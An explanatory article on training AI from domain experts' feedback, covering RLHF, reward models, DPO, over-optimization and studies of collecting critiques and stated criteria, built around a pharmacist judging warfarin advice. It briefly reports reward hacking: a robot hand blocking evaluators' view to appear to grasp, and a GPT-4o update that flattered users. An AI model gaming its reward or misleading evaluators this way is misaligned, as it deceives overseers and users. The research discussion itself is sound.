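# Training AI on experts' key points and suggestions

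## From an expert's judgment to a training signal

Developers usually build a chatbot or similar AI system in two stages. They first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then adjust it to give answers people want. The second stage uses human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the model based on those judgments. Most often the judgment is a *vote*, a record of which of two or more outputs a person preferred, with no reason given. Sometimes it is a *score*, a single number given to one output.

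A physician who reads a treatment summary can mark the sentence that is wrong, name the standard it fails or rewrite it. Training on experts' key points and suggestions means collecting this kind of detailed feedback from *domain experts* and finding a way to train on it. Domain experts are people whose professional knowledge makes their judgment of an output worth learning from.

Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The chatbot produces two equally clear answers. Answer A spends four paragraphs on doses, meals and stomach upset but omits the bleeding risk. Answer B is two sentences long and states that risk. A pharmacist compares them and prefers B because the omission in A matters. The European Society of Cardiology, in *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers*, describes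 Danish data on 51,794 people who took blood thinners for a clot, in which ibuprofen raised the risk of an internal bleed 1.79 times. The NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, advises patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it.

### How votes train a model

The standard way to use that preference is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The *policy* is the model being trained to produce outputs, and the *reward model* is a second model trained to judge outputs in a person's place. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the whole procedure at OpenAI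 to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, and their steps are still standard.

The developer first samples several answers to the same prompt. Labelers then read the answers in pairs and pick the better one; Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Labelers often also record how strongly they prefer the winner, for instance on a five-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training. He also points out that the winner is only better than the answer it was compared with. If both answers had omitted the bleeding risk, the pharmacist would still have picked one of them as better.

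A policy in training produces far more outputs than anyone could read, so the votes go into a reward model that can score any output automatically. The step from votes to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that a person picks B as

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

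If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If B is one point ahead, it is 73 percent, and at two points, 88 percent. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The developer adjusts it until the formula makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each vote, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the chosen answer. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A high reward therefore means that an answer is likely to be preferred to other answers to the same prompt, not that it is safe.

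In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps outputs close to the kind on which the reward model learned. The results were good: people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human-written summaries.

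Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method (DPO) raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It has the same objective as RLHF because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's can serve as the reward.

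### Over-optimization

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and training can magnify its errors. *Over-optimization* is the point in training at which the reward model's score still rises while the expert's judgment of the outputs falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49 percent each, and the third has a probability of 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature, and the rare answer has so much of that feature that it earns the highest reward. Before training, the flaw is hard to notice because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Training then moves probability toward the answer with the highest reward, and with enough optimization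 the model almost always gives the rare answer. Average quality falls from about 0.74 to near 0.4.

For the pharmacist, the irrelevant feature could be length. If the longer answers in earlier votes had usually also been the more complete ones, the reward model would reward length, and training would push the policy toward answers like A. Stiennon and colleagues measured this bias in summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. They also asked labelers to judge policies optimized to different degrees against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

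Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect and fitted curves to it, using a "gold" reward model in place of human voters. The effect also occurs in DPO-type methods, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a curve of the same form to them, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer, which does no harm because it leaves the ranking intact. The harm depends on whether the error favors outputs that training can reach.

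Over-optimization is hard to notice during training because the metric the developer watches keeps improving. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. Collecting new votes and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round of retraining gains less than the one before.

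### The same judgment in seven forms

A vote for B leaves out what the pharmacist knows about why B is better. The pharmacist could give the developer the same judgment in other forms.

| Form | What the pharmacist records |
|---|---|
| Vote | B is better than A. |
| Score | A gets 2 out of 7, B gets 6. |
| Marked span | Highlights the bleeding sentence in B as good, and "Take one or two tablets with food" in A as bad. |
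| Stated criterion | "An answer about painkillers for someone on a blood thinner must state the bleeding risk." |
| Critique | "A is fine on doses but leaves out the fact this patient most needs." |
| Suggestion | "Open with the bleeding risk and mention paracetamol as the alternative." |
| Edit | Inserts at the top of A: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed. It makes bleeding more likely." |

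A *marked span* is a stretch of text, or a region of an image, that a person highlights as good or bad. Marked spans and stated criteria are both *key points*, meaning parts or properties of an output that the expert singles out as important. A marked span applies only to the answer that contains it, while a criterion also applies to answers that no model has written yet. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes feedback on specific cases, such as a radiologist's labels for particular scans, from general feedback about the domain, such as the same radiologist's advice on which region of a scan to look at. Marked spans cannot directly identify an omission, which is the fault in Answer A. The pharmacist can only highlight a sentence that the omission makes dangerous.

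The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) groups feedback into orderings, numbers and language, which is enough to classify most borderline cases. A ranking of four answers is still an ordering, equivalent to six pairwise votes. A rating on several criteria (say, clarity 6, accuracy 5, completeness 1) is still numbers, though it is more informative than one score because it shows that A's problem is completeness. It doesn't identify the missing fact, and if the developer chose the criteria in advance, the pharmacist couldn't add a criterion.

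A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that someone uses to check an output item by item. It can look like both language and numbers, because the criteria are written in words and checking an answer against them produces scores. It therefore matters a good deal whether the pharmacist wrote the rubric or only filled it in.

Critiques, suggestions and edits are also easy to confuse. A *critique* comments on what is good or bad in an output and may leave the remedy open. A *suggestion* describes a change, and an *edit* makes it. Many texts would satisfy the suggestion to open with the bleeding risk, so the person or model carrying it out has to choose among them and may choose badly. An edit specifies the exact wording but doesn't explain it, so it doesn't show whether the pharmacist cared about the warning itself or about its place at the top. The survey groups suggestions with critiques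 as descriptive language, and edits with complete rewrites as prescriptive language. Unlike an edit, a complete rewrite doesn't show which parts of the original the expert was content to keep.

Richer forms of feedback convert easily into poorer ones. A developer can treat the edited answer as the winner of a vote against the original and train with RLHF or DPO as before, but the training no longer singles out the inserted sentence as what mattered. Recovering richer feedback from votes requires guesswork. Votes have remained the default partly for this reason, and partly because they capture overall preference well; in the survey's measurement on one dataset, they held most of the information needed to recover it. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a tension between expressive feedback, which suits the person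 giving it, and learnable feedback, which a training procedure can turn into an update. They regard votes as a very limited part of the feedback people could provide.

### What an expert wants and what an expert records

The *expert's objective* is what the expert wants outputs to achieve, whether or not they can state it in full. The pharmacist, for example, wants something like pain relief without a bleed, for a patient who understands what to do. The seven forms of feedback are evidence of the objective, not the objective itself. In Casper and colleagues' notation, the person has a reward function that nobody observes, and the feedback depends on the person, the examples shown and random noise. Feedback can mislead even when the person giving it is careful. In one experiment they cite, people judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the robot learned to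 put its hand in their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it.

Written reasons can miss the objective too. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals which criteria they had used. The researchers then adjusted a language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to information about the expert's background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may have been unable to put part of their judgment into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalizations. The comparison used a single technique for editing a fairly small model. The result is a reason not to equate a criterion with an objective, but it is much weaker evidence that criteria are useless.

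Domain experts are more skilled than the crowd workers who supply most votes, but their votes are also harder for developers to check. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling firms, trained them, and compared their votes with the researchers' own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The researchers could make this check because they could judge a summary themselves. A developer who knows no pharmacology cannot check the pharmacist's vote this way, and might read answer A without noticing that anything is missing. Chen and colleagues add that someone must translate what a doctor or lawyer says into a change to the data, the loss function or the model's parameters, which is far easier when the feedback comes from another engineer.

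Asking more lay people does not supply the missing knowledge. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers consistently preferred explanations by language models to human-written ones, even though the models' texts scored lower on expert-derived communication standards. Readers seemed to prefer them for their structure, clarity and neutral tone. The standards concerned communication style more than medical accuracy, but a crowd with the same tastes might well choose the long, orderly answer A.

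Experts' time is also scarce. Lambert puts a smaller contract for ordinary preference data at about half a million dollars, and few projects could buy pharmacists' hours on that scale. More votes also bring diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the improvement training can achieve grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of votes, provided the policy may move far enough from its starting point to use them. By that rule, going from a thousand votes to a million multiplies the achievable gain by about 1.4. A pharmacist with one free afternoon will therefore gain little by voting faster, though the rate for real pharmacists could differ because the votes in their experiments came from a large reward model.

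## How much a vote and a comment each reveal about an objective

A vote and a comment are both evidence about what the expert wants, so they can be weighed on one scale. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) do this by treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The choice is evidence about a hidden reward function, which here stands for the expert's objective. In their paper, the rewards belong to paths a robot might take, but a chatbot's answers can replace the paths.

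### One formula for every form of feedback

To apply the model, a developer has to decide which options the person was choosing among (the choice set, C) and what each option means in terms of outputs (the grounding). The second decision is necessary because only outputs have rewards. The instruction "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, so the model replaces it with all the paths that stay off the water and averages their rewards. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c* is then

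$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\bar r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\,\bar r(c)}}$$

where r̄(c) is the average reward of the outputs that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For a vote, the options are the two answers and each stands for itself. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models already use.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make large mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more often. Jeon and colleagues justify this with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If a modeler knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, this formula is the only one that adds no further assumption. The formula doesn't fit a pharmacist who favors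 long answers out of habit, because that error goes the same way every time.

The options a person turned down matter as much as the one they chose. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it to stay still, so they probably don't want it to just stand there.

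An edit reveals exactly as much as one vote if the pharmacist was choosing only between the original answer and the edited one, but it is much stronger evidence if the pharmacist could have made any of a thousand changes. Nobody recorded the other 999 options, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can make the inferred reward worse. With a bad enough model of the person, the robot could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

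### The pharmacist's vote and comment

The pharmacist's vote for B is ambiguous, because B both states the bleeding risk and is much shorter than A. Suppose a developer considers three possible objectives (a safety warning, clarity and brevity) and thinks them equally likely at first. A pharmacist who cares about the warning or about brevity would very probably vote for B. One who cares only about clarity would be equally likely to vote for either answer, because both are equally clear. The developer multiplies the starting probability of each objective by the probability that a pharmacist with that objective would vote for B, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. All the numbers here are invented.

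| | Safety warning | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a vote for B under each objective | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **After the vote** | **0.39** | **0.22** | **0.39** |
| Chance of the comment, if comments track motives well | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **After the vote and this comment** | **0.82** | **0.06** | **0.12** |
| Chance of the comment, if comments track motives poorly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
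| **After the vote and this comment** | **0.46** | **0.19** | **0.35** |

The vote makes clarity less likely to be the objective but leaves safety and brevity equally likely. The pharmacist then adds a comment, "it names the bleeding risk". If 70 percent of pharmacists who care about the warning would write this, and 10 percent of other pharmacists would, the probability that the objective is safety rises to 0.82. The developer started with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The vote removed 0.05 bits and the comment removed another 0.68.

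The gain depends on how well the comment reflects the motive. Stated reasons can be rationalizations, and a pharmacist who simply liked the short answer might still mention bleeding. With chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the comment removes only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than the vote did.

The difference between a vote and a comment affects how well the developer can predict a new judgment, such as a pharmacist's choice between a long answer that includes the warning and a short one that omits it. Suppose a pharmacist who wants the warning picks the long answer with probability 0.9, one who wants clarity with probability 0.5, and one who wants brevity with probability 0.1. After the vote alone, the developer predicts a 50 percent chance that the pharmacist will pick the long answer. Adding a good comment raises this to 78 percent, and adding a poor one raises it to 55 percent.

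More votes on pairs like A and B would never break the tie between safety and brevity, but a vote on the new pair would. If the pharmacist picked the long answer, the probabilities would move from 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39 to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, which is most of what the good comment achieved. So votes can identify an objective if someone chooses the pairs well. But a developer who knows no pharmacology wouldn't think of building that pair, and might not have had the bleeding risk on the list of candidates.

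Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that, for a given objective, the comment is independent of the vote. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine several kinds of feedback. The assumption is doubtful when someone writes a comment to justify a vote they have just cast. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that types of feedback might inform one another but might also have their own biases. A developer who ignores links between types may count the same evidence twice.

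Jeon and colleagues also propose using the formula to choose what to ask for next. They would request the type of feedback that should remove the most uncertainty, after allowing for the human time it takes. They tested this with simulated people on small grid worlds, choosing between demonstrations (the person shows the best path) and comparisons of two paths. Demonstrations worked better early on, when the robot had little information about the objective, and comparisons worked better later, for refining its estimate. If this carries over to text, a developer should ask the pharmacist for a rewrite or a comment first and for votes afterwards.

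### What a person leaves unmentioned

What a comment leaves out is also informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. Its main task is choosing tasty mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features, such as color, smell and weight, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A person picks the better of two mushrooms, then says which has the better color, smell and so on, and finally describes which features drove the choice. The reward model trains on both the overall votes and the feature votes.

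The method uses the description to create more data. If a person mentions only color and smell, it infers that the other four features didn't matter for this pair. It swaps the values of those four features between the two mushrooms in every combination and keeps the verdict, so one vote can yield up to 15 more. If a pharmacist mentioned the bleeding risk but not the length, the same step would create the pair the developer didn't think of, in which a long answer with the warning beats a short one without it.

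In simulations with error-free answers, the full method reached an accurate reward model with fewer examples than any of the three simpler versions, and votes alone did worst. The full method's advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. In a second task, GPT-4 converted real people's written descriptions of flight preferences, such as "american or delta prefered", into lists of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again beat votes alone.

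Peng and colleagues then ran the mushroom task with 36 people recruited online, 12 for each of three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 queries. Reward models trained on the full set of questions were again the most accurate. People who answered the full set were not significantly more frustrated (p = 0.19) or slower (p = 0.41) than people who only voted. People who compared features without writing a description were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and slower (p = 0.03). It is odd that an extra task should make the work easier, and with 12 people in each group the pattern could be chance.

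The study has a more serious limitation as evidence about experts. The researchers gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness, so they knew the objective exactly and had no motive of their own to misreport. A pharmacist may have left length out of the comment because it seemed too obvious or too petty to mention, and the method would then train the reward model on the false inference that length didn't matter. Swapping features is also much harder in text than in a table of mushrooms. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping the toxicity of two outputs.

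### Learning from comments over many rounds

The pharmacist example has only one comment and three candidate objectives. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives written feedback over many rounds and may have an enormous number of candidates. The learner never sees a reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each a written description of the task complete enough to determine the reward of any answer. A *verifier* checks each hypothesis against the feedback, and the learner discards those that don't fit. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best answer, the learner gives it. Otherwise, it tries the answer with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

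How fast this works depends on what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of answers in which each could still turn out surprisingly good or bad, even after feedback on all the earlier ones. They calculate it for a puzzle in which the learner must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with n possibilities for each step. The last column of the table gives its value for five steps with ten possibilities each, ignoring constant factors.

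| Feedback on an attempt | Closest form of expert feedback | Dimension grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | Score | n^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | Marked span | n × L | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | Suggestion or edit | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | Complete rewrite | constant | 1 |

This comparison is with scores, but votes would do no better in this puzzle. Two wrong solutions have the same reward, so a vote between them would be random.

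The main theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses over T rounds compared with always giving the best answer. Leaving out logarithmic factors in T, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

where N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. Because T to the power 3/4 grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero if d stays finite. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, by this measure, as long as the verifier can use the feedback to tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. A comment such as "fine on doses" might not meet that requirement.

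The regret bound holds under three conditions. The learner must be able to compute an answer's reward from a hypothesis, it must have a verifier, and the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well as any other. Occasional misreadings average out, but systematic ones add a loss of order √Δ to the bound in every round, where Δ is the verifier's average error on the true hypothesis. Further comments don't remove this loss. A pharmacist who always cites safety, whatever the real motive, would break the third condition, as the poorly tracking comment did in the worked example.

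This explains well why comments *can* be so much more efficient, but the exponential gap comes from a puzzle with a single right answer and feedback that is always accurate. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the learner. The algorithm usually collected more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. The feedback in these tests did not come from experts, and the learner used it in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

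### Evidence that votes carry most of the information

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* found that, in real annotations, scores and written reasons added only a little information to what the vote alone supplied. The data came from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which annotators chose between two answers, scored how strongly they preferred their choice and wrote a short reason. The survey trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on each annotator's vote, score and reason to predict which answer the majority of annotators had preferred. It measured information as the drop in the classifier's uncertainty, in bits.

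But this comparison heavily favors votes, because the quantity to be recovered was the majority preference, which each annotator's vote had helped determine. Suppose three annotators vote by tossing coins. Any one of them will still match the majority 75 percent of the time, so a single vote carries 0.19 bits of information about the majority even though the votes have nothing to do with the answers. The way the dataset was built strengthens this effect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five annotations for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Agreement in the resulting data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), so one annotator's vote almost determines the majority vote.

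Such a test would miss what the comment adds in the pharmacist's case. The vote fully answers whether the pharmacist prefers B to A, so the comment adds zero bits on that question. But the vote reveals little about what the pharmacist wants from the next answer, and a good comment reveals a great deal. The survey similarly describes informativeness as "objective-dependent" and recommends richer feedback for specific aims such as locating an error in a chain of reasoning. The test's result does matter for a developer who only wants a model that people like better overall. For that purpose, one or two sentences of explanation per vote may not be worth paying for.

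The survey's appendix also reports three results that seem to favor comments, and they need the same care. Written reasons carried 0.892 bits of information about the strength of a preference, out of a possible 1.58 bits for three levels of strength, and roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons among annotators. However, Wang and colleagues had instructed annotators to open each reason by stating that one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, so the classifier could get the strength from the first sentence.

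For the second result, the researchers represented texts as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, then checked whether the difference between the comments on the two answers pointed the same way as the difference between the answers themselves. It did so weakly, with an average similarity of 0.070, where 1 is perfect alignment, against zero for shuffled data. The effect was larger for code than for multilingual tasks. The survey calls this actionability, but comments may resemble the answers they describe simply because they mention the same things, so the result isn't evidence that anyone could improve an answer by following the comment.

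The third result concerns disagreement among annotators. According to the survey's appendix, a prediction based only on the text of the two answers explained 10.4 percent of the variance. The researchers left out the annotators' reasons because people write them together with their votes. The figure therefore shows that some pairs of answers are more contentious than others. It is not evidence about the value of comments, although the survey's introduction says that written feedback explains the disagreement.

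A word count by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that the reasons contain information the votes don't. About 49 percent of the reasons used words about correctness, about the same share used words about clarity and structure, and 31 percent mentioned length or detail. In science and engineering tasks, where annotators needed a relevant degree, the share for correctness rose to 62 percent. Two annotators could vote for the same answer, one because it was accurate and the other because it was short, and the majority label would record them as agreeing.

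## Asking experts for their reasons

A comment helps a developer only if it reflects what the expert cares about, and that depends partly on how the developer asks for it. The simplest way is to request a written comment on each output. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did this for text, images, audio and video, asking annotators to criticize each output and then suggest improvements. To test whether comments made votes more consistent, ten annotators compared 100 pairs of outputs for each of eight kinds of task. In the seven tasks involving images, audio or video, agreement was 5 to 8 percentage points higher with comments than without. In the text-only task, it rose from 73.2 to 74.1 percent, which is within the margin of error.

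Writing a comment may make people look more closely, which would matter more for a video than for a paragraph. But Ji and colleagues also collected comments from AI models, and annotators who read the same comment might agree only because they read it. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistaken taste.

A questionnaire covers an expert's general standards rather than one output at a time. In Lin and colleagues' questionnaire, the nine experts described their professional background, explained how they assigned scores on each dimension, and then scored several example proposals with a short explanation for each. An expert needs to fill in a questionnaire only once, and the answers can apply to outputs that no model has written yet. But the expert must recall most of those standards without an output in view, and a fixed list of questions leaves no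 way to follow up on a vague answer.

### Questions from a language model

A language model can ask the follow-up questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation. In their example, a person says they enjoy articles about tennis. The person might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve, and the model could find out which by asking one more question.

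In the experiments, GPT-4 received a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and wrote the next question. Depending on the version, it asked yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, or made up a test case for the person to judge. After five minutes, GPT-4 read the transcript and predicted the person's answers to new cases. The person then answered the same cases. The score was the probability that GPT-4 had given to the person's real answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80 percent and the person answered "no", it scored 0.2.

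The 388 participants were mostly people recruited online. Each dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Questions from the model led to better final predictions than the paragraph in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to establish this for the bread question. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

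The advantage is modest, but a model that knows some pharmacology might think of the pair of answers that separates safety from brevity, which the developer in the pharmacist example would miss. The model's questions could also influence the expert's views. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the final answers of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. None of their topics required professional knowledge, and they leave legal and medical decisions to future work.

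### Claims and axes

Giving a reason is hard partly because it requires finding the difference that matters between two long texts. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses a language model to break each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. A second model rates each claim's relevance to the user's question. The interface prints less relevant claims in lighter gray and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers.

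This layout could show the pharmacist an omission without requiring them to remember four paragraphs, because the claim about bleeding in answer B would have no line connecting it to answer A. The gray text is riskier because if the relevance model underrated the bleeding claim, the interface would fade the one sentence that mattered.

Shi and colleagues tested the interface on 160 crowdworkers, each of whom compared five pairs of answers with it and five without it. With the interface, people picked the answer recorded as better in an existing dataset 66.3 percent of the time, against 61.6 percent without it (p = 0.03). The gain was larger, 6.4 points, after the researchers excluded people who were fully certain of their answers. However, the dataset's judgments came from other crowdworkers, so "better" here means preferred by a crowd. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that required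 professional knowledge, and they consider the method poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. The interface may help the pharmacist notice a reason, but it collects only a vote, so the developer would have to ask for the reason separately.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators recorded part of their reasons in their votes. They watched two videos of a robot at work, named the qualities that mattered and picked the better video on each one. Suppose one robot lifts a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. An overall vote would be hard to give and interpret, but separate votes on hygiene and care would be easy. The reward model changes the Bradley-Terry formula only by replacing r(B), the reward of video B, with r(B | l), its reward on the quality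 that the text l describes. Because the model receives the quality as text, it can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean nearly the same thing.

For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 comparisons of 295 pairs of videos, under 41 different labels. The researchers trained the robot on five axes: speed, smoothness, hygiene, quality of plating and damage to the toast. Across four real-world tasks, the robots' success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than with the next best method.

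This result supports using several axes instead of one overall vote, but it is weak evidence for letting people choose the axes. Annotators named their own axes only in the toast task, and the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three. Torne and colleagues also say that annotators' criteria for folding shorts shifted from whether each fold happened to whether it left wrinkles, but their appendix lists the axes for that task as predefined. They did not compare axes that annotators chose with fixed ones.

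### What spoken reasons add and cost

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured both the value of people's reasons and the time it took to collect them. The 32 participants were professional annotators but not domain experts. Each compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either answer or "neutral". They then watched a replay of their on-screen activity and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each answer and how they had decided.

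The researchers then gave a language model between one and eight of a person's past judgments and had it predict their judgments on 60 other pairs. Averaged over four models, accuracy with votes alone was 48.9 percent for harmlessness and 50.1 percent for helpfulness. Adding the spoken reasoning raised it to 50.5 and 53.7 percent. Adding a log of clicks, scrolling and pauses lowered it to 45.7 and 49.2 percent, even though the log was free to collect.

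Spoken reasoning was therefore the most informative addition, but it also took by far the most time. A vote took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and the explanation took another 275 to 309 seconds. The table compares these times with what the other studies report.

| Method | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote alone (He and colleagues) | Professional annotators | 56–57 seconds per pair |
| Spoken reasoning after the vote (He and colleagues) | Professional annotators | 275–309 seconds more per pair |
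| Claim-by-claim comparison (Shi and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 18 seconds more per pair |
| Votes on several axes (Torne and colleagues) | Annotators of robot videos | About 1.85 times as fast per label as one overall vote |
| Questions from a model (Li and colleagues) | Mostly people recruited online | 5 minutes per person, once |
| Questionnaire (Lin and colleagues) | Business-proposal experts | Not reported |

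The speed of voting on several axes is measured per label. Annotators gave about five labels for each pair of toast videos, so a pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long as with a single vote.

At He and colleagues' rates, a pharmacist could cast about 250 votes in four hours, or about 40 with spoken reasons. The extra votes may be more useful at first. Going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness, while going from four to eight added almost nothing. This suggests collecting a handful of votes and then asking for reasons, the reverse of the order that worked better in Jeon and colleagues' simulations. The two tasks differ, though. He and colleagues were predicting further votes, and past votes are naturally good examples for that.

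The best setup used eight examples with spoken reasoning, which would take about 40 minutes of talking per person. Its accuracy was 58.1 percent for harmlessness and 55.8 percent for helpfulness, compared with 48.2 and 50.0 percent for the same model with no information about the person. But He and colleagues found no significant gain over always guessing each person's most frequent answer, which takes much less effort. The spoken reasons did contain information about individuals, but five extra minutes per item is a lot of time for so little information.

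### Nine experts and their stated criteria

All these methods assume that people can say what they value. Lin and colleagues tested that assumption on domain experts, and most of their results count against it. Three of the experts were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry, with 6.4 years of experience on average. They had scored business proposals that an AI system generated from patents, using six dimensions including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

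The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1 8B to predict each expert's scores. They used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights in a model to insert new knowledge while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Each edit used a few of the expert's scored examples. The first version also included the expert's background, the second added the expert's stated criteria, and the third added the explanations of example scores. The table gives the percentage of scores that the model then matched exactly.

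| Expert | Unedited model | Background | Background and criteria | Background, criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| B | 23.2 | 31.9 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| C | 2.3 | 23.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| F | 15.3 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| G | 15.0 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| H | 14.4 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
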